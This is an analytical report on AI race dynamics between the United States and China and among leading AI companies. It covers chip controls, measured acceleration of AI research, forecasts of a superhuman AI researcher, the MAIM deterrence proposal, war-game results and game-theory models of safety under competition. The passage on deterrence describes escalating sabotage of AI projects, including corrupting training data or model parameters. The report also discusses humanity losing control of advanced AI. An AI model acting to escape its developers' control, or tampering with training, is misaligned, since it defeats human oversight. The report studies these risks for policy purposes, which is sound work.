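Chips provide the clearest evidence that each side is reacting to the other. After the American controls, China worked harder to replace foreign equipment. According to oiip, a rule from late 2025 requires Chinese chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. In a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, former ASML engineers have reverse-engineered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, although it was unclear in June 2026 whether it fully worked. Washington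 responded by extending its restrictions to spare parts and single components, and in May 2026 members of Congress proposed making allies follow the same rules. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect".

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that they did not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Technology controls have since moved closer to that level. China proposed its own export controls on AI technologies that same month, and the United States began restricting remote access to chips in November.

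### Do the companies race?

A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies. The evidence for the second race is considerably stronger.

The leading American companies compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and most say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. They race each other even though their leaders view the race with China differently. Chan told The News International that Amodei sees the race with China as a matter of security, while Altman and Zuckerberg see it mainly as an economic one.

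Some AI companies have believed that being first would be decisive. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction could still come true, since it was about later models, but so far three companies share the frontier and nothing has locked anyone out. Anthropic itself started in 2021, years after OpenAI and DeepMind, and caught up. Companies that were first have mostly gained customers, revenue and an easier time hiring.

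The companies react to one another. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, Altman declared one at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, and postponed other products, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. These instructions to staff are good evidence because a chief executive has little reason to reorganise a company for show. Public complaints about pressure from rivals are weaker evidence because they may be excuses.

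Spending is harder to interpret, because companies might all spend more at the same time either to beat their rivals or because they see the same growing demand. Chan attributes American laboratories' enormous purchases of computing power to the race among them, and cites estimates that the country will spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027. Company leaders' explanations suggest that rivalry accounts for at least part of the spending. In 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being late to superintelligence was the greater risk, which makes sense only if someone else might get there first.

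### American and Chinese developers

Chinese developers are an intermediate case. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer contrasts this ambition with their budgets, noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Zhipu is small, so Alibaba makes a fairer comparison. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Bradford's figure of $700 billion for four American companies in 2026 averages $175 billion each, nearly ten times as much.

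Chinese companies have less capital and cannot buy all the chips they want, so their small budgets do not prove a lack of ambition. But small budgets do affect how they compete, and Chan sees the companies "racing along other axes", such as efficiency and adoption. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

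Chinese and American AI companies react to each other's releases. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. When DeepSeek's R1 became popular in January 2025, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases.

| Rivals | Same aim? | Does being first matter? | Do they react? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
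| US and Chinese governments | Yes for chips and markets; not shown for superintelligence | For months in models, probably longer in chips | Yes, most clearly over chips | A race for chips and markets, but not an established race to superintelligence |
| Leading American AI companies | Yes | Yes for revenue and hiring; no permanent lead so far | Yes, often within weeks | A race |
| American and Chinese developers | Partly | Less for Chinese companies, which can follow cheaply | Yes, in both directions | A chase, with the Americans in front |
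| The superpowers and other states | Mostly not | Little, if good models stay available | Mostly one way | Not a race |
| States and platforms | No, they disagree over who is in control | No | Yes | A struggle over control |

### Can belief in a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous partly because it could come true. If American officials believe China is racing, they might cut off its supply of chips and urge their own companies on. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the United States means to keep them down and start a crash programme, which American officials would take as proof that they were right. Something like this may have happened with nuclear missiles. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union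 greatly enlarged its own force, though it had other reasons to do so after the Cuban missile crisis.

To show that the same is happening with AI, one would need evidence that the belief had little basis at the start, that it changed American policy, that American policy changed China's, and that China would not have done the same anyway. For chips, there is good evidence that each side's policy changed the other's. The last claim is doubtful, because China had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal by 2015, seven years before the controls of October 2022. The controls probably made an existing programme more urgent.

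On AGI, the critics' own evidence partly undercuts their argument. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the AI+ plan is very much in line with how Chinese leaders imagined the technology six years earlier. If so, years of American race talk have not yet produced a Chinese race to AGI. That could still happen, but the critics cannot use China's steadiness to show that there is no race and also claim that the talk has already created one. The talk also had some basis in Chinese policy. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race emerged in 2017, the year China published its plan to lead the world.

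*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that supporters of racing usually make the opposite claim, that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, American restraint would achieve nothing. Hyams, a former technology executive who now campaigns for AI regulation, expects that China would slow down if the United States did, because Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and rely heavily on distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Both claims are guesses about a situation that has never occurred. Hyams is probably right to some degree, but how far depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress, which is disputed.

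Timing could help to test the self-fulfilling claim. If Beijing ordered its companies to pool their chips soon after an American announcement, and officials cited the announcement as the reason, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If the order followed a technical breakthrough instead, the technology would be the more likely cause. The evidence available is only two phrases in official documents, but it points towards technology. China's Politburo first called for attention to general AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Five-Year Plan mentioned it in 2026, when the White House was saying less about AGI than it had under Biden.

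Talk of a race can also do harm by weakening people in China who favour caution, even if it doesn't change China's aims. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its plan for winning the AI race. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

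## How could the competition develop?

The competition for chips and markets could continue for decades, or it could end abruptly if one side gained a lead that nobody else could close. Strategists and forecasters mostly describe four paths, which can overlap. For example, two blocs could compete for a long time, and a runaway lead would give the losing side a reason to attack.

| Path | Mechanism | What it needs | Early signs |
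|---|---|---|---|
| Long contest | Rivals copy each advance within months | Methods keep leaking, and nobody uses force | The best model changes hands; the gap between American and Chinese models stays small |
| Runaway lead | AI speeds up AI research | AI does most of the research, and rivals cannot copy the results | The gap lengthens on the same tests; companies keep their best models for internal use |
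| Technology blocs | Each restriction leads the other side to build a substitute | Both sides can make adequate chips, and their partners accept higher costs | Separate suppliers and standards; other countries have to choose |
| Escalation | A side that fears falling behind steals, sabotages or attacks | Leaders think the lead will be decisive and that an attack would work | Damage to data centres; open threats against AI projects |

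### A long contest with small leads

Events up to December 2026 fit this path best, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier. New methods spread through publication, distillation, theft and researchers changing jobs. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage alone could make any advantage short-lived.

A long contest could still have winners in areas such as hacking or economic growth, but nobody would become what Putin called "the ruler of the world".

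This path lasts only as long as followers can copy new advances quickly enough to keep up with the leaders. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let many developers eventually build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would help the followers. The main threat to this path is that research could speed up so much that a lead of a few months would equal years of progress at today's pace.

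### A runaway lead

An AI company can use its own models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. If this produces better models sooner, those models speed up the next round of research. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, calls the fully automated version of this process an "intelligence recursion". Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

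No company is known to have reached full automation, but AI already appears to be speeding up research. The best public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on the assessment. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025.

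The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The 1.4 figure may be more useful for judging the contest, because a company can speed up simply by catching up with its rivals. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

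#### An illustration of how a lead grows or shrinks

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. Progress is counted here in "ordinary months", meaning what a developer achieved in a month before AI helped with research. If each developer works at a constant speed:

gap after t months = 6 + (leader's speed − rival's speed) × t

The table gives the gap after a year. The speeds are assumptions, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.

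| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Gap in ordinary months | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 months |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 6 | 3.5 months |
| 1.7 | 1 | 14.4 | 14.4 months |
| 1.7 | 2.2 (with copying) | 0 | None |
| 3 | 1.7 | 21.6 | 12.7 months |
| 10 | 1.7 | 105.6 | 62 months |

Constant speeds are unrealistic, because the rival's research should also speed up as its own models improve. If each developer's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, the rival always reaches each level of AI capability six months after the leader. But as the leader speeds up, it makes more progress in those six months. At ten times the ordinary speed, it makes as much progress in six months as it would ordinarily make in five years.

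Faster research does not necessarily lengthen a lead, but it makes a lead of the same length more valuable. A leader six months ahead would have that time to exploit an advantage that once took years to build.

Having more chips would also lengthen the delay. Parrack estimates that the extra chips make a leading American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a Chinese competitor would need almost 23 months to do what the leader does in 12, and a six-month delay would grow to about 17 months. The delay has not grown this much yet, probably in part because of copying.

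The central question is therefore whether copying will keep working. Rivals cannot distil a model that its developer uses only internally, but they may be able to steal it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that companies could stop the most capable states from doing this. Stopping them could take years of extreme effort and might force out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

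#### When could it happen?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the timing of this path in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

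Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if it must also match a slower pace in May.

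The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use Anthropic's data, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. The forecasters' dates have also moved a great deal. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the same group. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), one forecaster moved their median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a small change.

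By November the forecasters thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then, and they could not firmly explain the error. Their forecast is a good reason to take 2027 seriously as a possible date, but it could easily change again.

### Technology blocs

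If Washington and Beijing keep responding to each other's chip restrictions, the world could end up with two sets of chips, models and cloud services, each with its own customers. These would be the "techno-blocs" Weymouth describes, though with less trade between them than there is now.

China's quotas for domestic chipmaking equipment and American restrictions on renting chips remotely are among the early signs of division. But Washington still considers licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, and a developer in Brazil can run a Chinese open-weight model on an American chip. The evidence of division would be stronger if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, or if American officials refused chips to countries that use Chinese ones.

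Separation might reduce quarrels over supplies, but it could also remove a reason for restraint. A war over Taiwan today would cut off chips that both American and Chinese companies want. If China could make equally good chips at home, it would lose less by blockading the island.

### Escalation and the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened, so they respond in kind and everyone may end up less safe. AI is especially likely to create this dilemma because a government can use the same model to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's, and a data centre used for online shopping may look much the same from outside as one used to design weapons.

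Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead and both enter a crisis expecting to win. The prospect of automated research would increase the danger, because a government that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead within a year would have little time to respond.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning this fear into a source of stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state pursuing superintelligence could either gain the power to dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project. If every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from seeking a monopoly. The paper calls this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine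 of mutual assured destruction.

Attackers could escalate in steps. They might begin by spying on researchers, then secretly corrupt training data or a model's parameters, and then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, then broader hostilities. Defence is harder than attack. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

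Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM is already the default situation, but that states must work to keep it stable. They want states to build data centres far from cities, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

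Detection may be harder than they suggest. They note that a flaw in the messaging program Slack or in an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, but stolen documents still need interpreting. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and extensive data from the company, yet both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain what the evidence meant. A foreign intelligence agency might easily mistake a new product for an intelligence recursion, or the reverse.

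It is also unclear where a state should draw its red line. AI research has no equivalent of a nuclear test, and its pace can rise from 1.4 to 1.7 to 3 times the usual rate without any obvious moment to attack. A state risks attacking an ordinary business if it strikes early and acting too late if it waits. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself says that defining these thresholds is one of the problems with no neat technical solution.

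Attacks are also harder if a company can divide its work among many data centres. The attacker then has to hit several sites, which counts as a move to broader hostilities on the proposal's own escalation scale. Some of the sites may also be in neutral countries. The largest sites may not be necessary, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with a fairly modest amount of computing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising, partly because mutual sabotage would slow both sides. But they expect deterrence to delay AI rather than stop it permanently. They also warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

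History partly supports these doubts. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges but did not end the country's nuclear programme. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage seems a plausible way to gain time but a much less reliable basis for lasting peace.

### Three risks and how they connect

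In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would create a "triple risk". A country could be overtaken by its rival, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They see fear as the main link between these risks, because a state that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can, or may hurry and neglect safety.

The link between falling behind and war is more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but also make leaders careless about losing control. Persuading governments that superintelligence is near could therefore reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of war,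 because they might take more care with their own projects while growing more afraid of other projects.

The link between racing and losing control of AI is stronger because it does not depend on China's intentions. American companies are already racing one another, so they have a reason to hurry even if Beijing is not trying to reach superintelligence first. How much harm hurrying does depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and experts disagree about that.

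The main opposing argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that the United States should race because a "healthy lead" would give it time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues reasonably object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety. In the six-month illustration, the leader could pause for up to six months before its rival caught up, but only if it knew the size of its lead and nobody had stolen its work.

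Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing similar knowledge about AI could reduce the risk of losing control, with little disadvantage to the country that shares it. It would do less to ease the fear of being overtaken, and some safety methods might also make a rival's models more useful.

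### What happened in 43 rehearsals

Researchers have also explored these paths by asking people to act them out. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described a game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 sessions of a later version, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

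Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, openly or in secret. A facilitator then works out what happens.

In the games, theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. American companies typically sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Players for the Chinese government and a Chinese company spent most of their turns at the same table, although nobody had told them to. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

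Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so a single winner was less common than the word "race" implies. Conflict over Taiwan could disrupt chip supplies but rarely decided the game. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one team cheated.

These results are useful for finding moves that planners might overlook, but they are weak evidence of how often real governments would make them. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged whether players' actions worked, and co-wrote the paper. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worried about AI risk, and none of the in-person games took place in China.

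The rules also influenced the endings. When a breakthrough became public, or the facilitator introduced one as an independent discovery, several teams could build on it at once, which made simultaneous finishes more likely. Players may also gamble more freely on a last turn than a president would, because they don't have to live with the consequences.

### What can middle powers do?

In early versions of the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams without advanced AI research, or authority over it, had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. That is discouraging for countries such as Canada or South Korea if they hope to steer the contest, but most of them have the more modest aim of staying secure and getting good AI on acceptable terms.

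| Option | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Join a bloc, as the United Arab Emirates did by hosting American data centres | Chips and investment | The stronger partner can change the terms |
| Buy from both sides | Lower prices and the freedom to switch | Either side may demand a choice |
| Control something others need, as the Netherlands does with lithography | Bargaining power | Rivals try to replace it, and allies try to direct its use |
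| Run open-weight models on domestic computers | Service continues if a supplier withdraws | The models are usually months behind the frontier |
| Become good at testing models, as Britain has | An early look at new models | Developers may stop cooperating |
| Pool money with other middle powers | Shared data centres or a joint laboratory | Slow decisions, and still far less money than the largest companies |

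In a long contest, countries that buy from both sides and use open models should do well, because being a few months behind rarely matters to a hospital or a tax office. If the world divides into blocs, neutrality would become harder to maintain and control of a scarce component would become more valuable. If the contest escalates, hosting a superpower's data centres would become a liability, because the host could become a target.

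A runaway lead would be the hardest case for middle powers. Open models could fall years behind, and a leader whose AI could design better machines might no longer need Dutch equipment or Emirati land. Middle powers would therefore do best to negotiate guarantees of access early, while the leading countries still need their customers, sites and machines.

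## What do mathematical models say about racing and safety?

A developer that fears losing a race has a reason to skimp on safety, but also a reason to be careful, because a disaster could ruin everyone, including the winner. Economists and AI researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when each reason is stronger. No AI race has ended in disaster, so nobody can fit these models to data. Their numbers illustrate how incentives work under stated assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk.

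### Racing to the Precipice

Several later models build on the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

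score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome. The winning team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The term e is "enmity", or how much the team dislikes a rival succeeding safely. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

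A team with no rivals would choose complete safety. Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- **Undercut the leader.** The follower has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI is safe with probability just below s − Δ, so this option is worth almost s − Δ.

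The follower gains by undercutting if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

which means Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. With a lead of Δ = 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

To check the middle row, suppose the leader chose s = 0.6 instead of 0.4. The follower could then win with a safety level just below 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower would undercut the leader. At s = 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by undercutting.

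Both teams would do better if the leader chose complete safety and the follower stood aside, since the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and winning that way is worth more to it than 0.5, so the leader cannot trust it to stand aside.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams, n, and how much the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

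In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes its AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the added danger balance at s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams, n, rises, because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong.

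The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case in this table, but it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

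In this model, the race is always safest when no competitor knows anyone's capability, including its own. It is usually most dangerous when everyone's capability is public, because a leader with a rival close behind knows that it has to cut corners. But when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, public knowledge can be safer than each competitor knowing only its own capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on how much luck is involved. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give each of two states a probability of winning:

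probability that state 1 wins = exp(m × score₁) / [exp(m × score₁) + exp(m × score₂)]

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 88% at m = 10 and almost always at m = 30. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice approaches min(1, Δ/e), so the older model is the special case in which luck plays no part.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with e = 0.9, the two are equally risky when decisiveness (m) is about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time. Below that level, public information is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

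Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the supposed "missile gap". The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages" but offered no proof, and the United States rushed to catch up with a rival that in 1961 had 4 missiles to its own 40. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates the opposite case. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. For AI, the older warning against sharing information seems weak as long as research involves a lot of luck and a short lead decides little.

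### When safer technology leads to more risk

Better safety research could also make a race more dangerous, an effect economists call risk compensation. Drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes, and states may similarly use a powerful technology once it becomes a little safer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, modelled two states that learn about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that each use of the most powerful version causes a disaster:

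- Above about 20%, both states wait while one of them is ahead, and use the weaker version if they draw level.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version at every stage.

If engineers reduced the risk from 21% to 16%, each use would be safer, but the states would use the dangerous version far more often, so the overall chance of disaster would rise. Further improvements would reduce the overall risk, because the states would already be using the most powerful version and could not become more reckless.

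This is a reason to aim for large safety improvements, or to combine small ones with limits on use, but a poor reason to avoid safety research. Where enmity is high, states are more likely to use the dangerous version anyway, so even modest improvements tend to help.

Stafford and colleagues also argue that a close race is not always the most dangerous. If enmity is high and the state that is behind still has a reasonable chance of winning, it may gamble on a technology it barely understands, and it would become more careful if it caught up. If enmity is moderate or the gap is very large, the state that is behind gives up, and a wide gap is safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports similar risk-taking by people who were behind in a race game.

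### When regulation helps and when it hurts

All these models assume that competitors calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because others copy whoever earns the most. It simulates 100 developers that race in pairs. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

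Unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. The table shows what a developer earns when v = 1.5 and the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. A value of 1 means earning the whole prize at a safe developer's speed. A safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one because it always finishes second.

| Chance of setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
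|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

At 50%, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but each can gain by switching to unsafe development, so unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation would make both better off. At 20%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they reach the prize sooner, and a rule requiring safety would cost them money. At 90%, safe behaviour spreads without any rule.

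Developers as a group do better by acting safely when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/v, and safe behavior spreads without regulation when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%, and regulation helps only between them. With more than two teams, regulation helps over a wider range because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

The results change when the final prize is so distant that income along the way matters more. Safe strategies then dominate, but if the chance of a setback is low, developers can end up worse off by being too cautious. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator might need to encourage risk-taking in such cases.

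The model measures welfare by what developers earn on average. The analysis also covers setbacks that harm the other racers, but it leaves out the public. A 20% chance that a company loses its investment may be worth taking for a faster product, but people who would share in a catastrophe and not in the prize would want a much lower limit on the risk. So the finding that regulation can hurt is convincing for ordinary commercial failures, but much less so for disasters that spread to the public.

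### Are more rivals worse?

Two more recent models give opposite answers, although the economist Mattias Polborn worked on both. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every competitor ends up with a usable technology and that the most reckless competitor determines the risk for all. A competitor that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any stable outcome, all competitors choose the same level of risk, and the one that most wants to win determines how low that level can be.

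In a numerical example, each competitor considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and a technology 10% stronger than a single rival's wins about 95% of the time. Even in the least risky stable outcome, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two competitors and 32% with five.

More rivals improve safety in this case because cutting corners slightly is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe would harm the competitor that causes it just as much. However, the comparison assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than existing competitors. A real newcomer might be more reckless, and it would then set the level of risk for everyone.

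*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, and both the pace and the risk rise. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI's arrival to leave them worse off.

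A simplified example shows why that can be rational. Suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 1, and otherwise gives one of four equal firms a prize worth 1. Each firm that races has an expected loss of 0.125 (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.125). If one firm withdraws and the others continue at the same risk, its expected loss rises to 0.3, because it gives up its chance at the prize but would still be hit by the catastrophe. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, this logic helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while hurrying to build it.

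The number of firms also affects whether limiting their resources makes them safer. More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but when there are few firms, some of the extra resources can go to safety and reduce the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for consolidating the industry, and for a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to slow down.

The two models give different results for mergers. Combining five laboratories into two would reduce the risk if the laboratories share a limited supply of chips and researchers, but could increase it if the main danger comes from the most reckless laboratory. Both descriptions fit the industry to some extent. A single developer would be safest in all of these models because it has no competitors, but the models leave out the danger of giving one company or state that much power.

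### The assumptions behind the result

The formula s = min(1, Δ/e) depends on three assumptions: there is one winner, safety always slows progress, and everyone shares the harm. The table relaxes each in turn, with the lead still at Δ = 0.2. These variants are simple modifications of the model and do not appear in Armstrong and colleagues' paper.

| Version | Leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
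|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Δ/e | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second place pays enough to halve enmity | 2Δ/e | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
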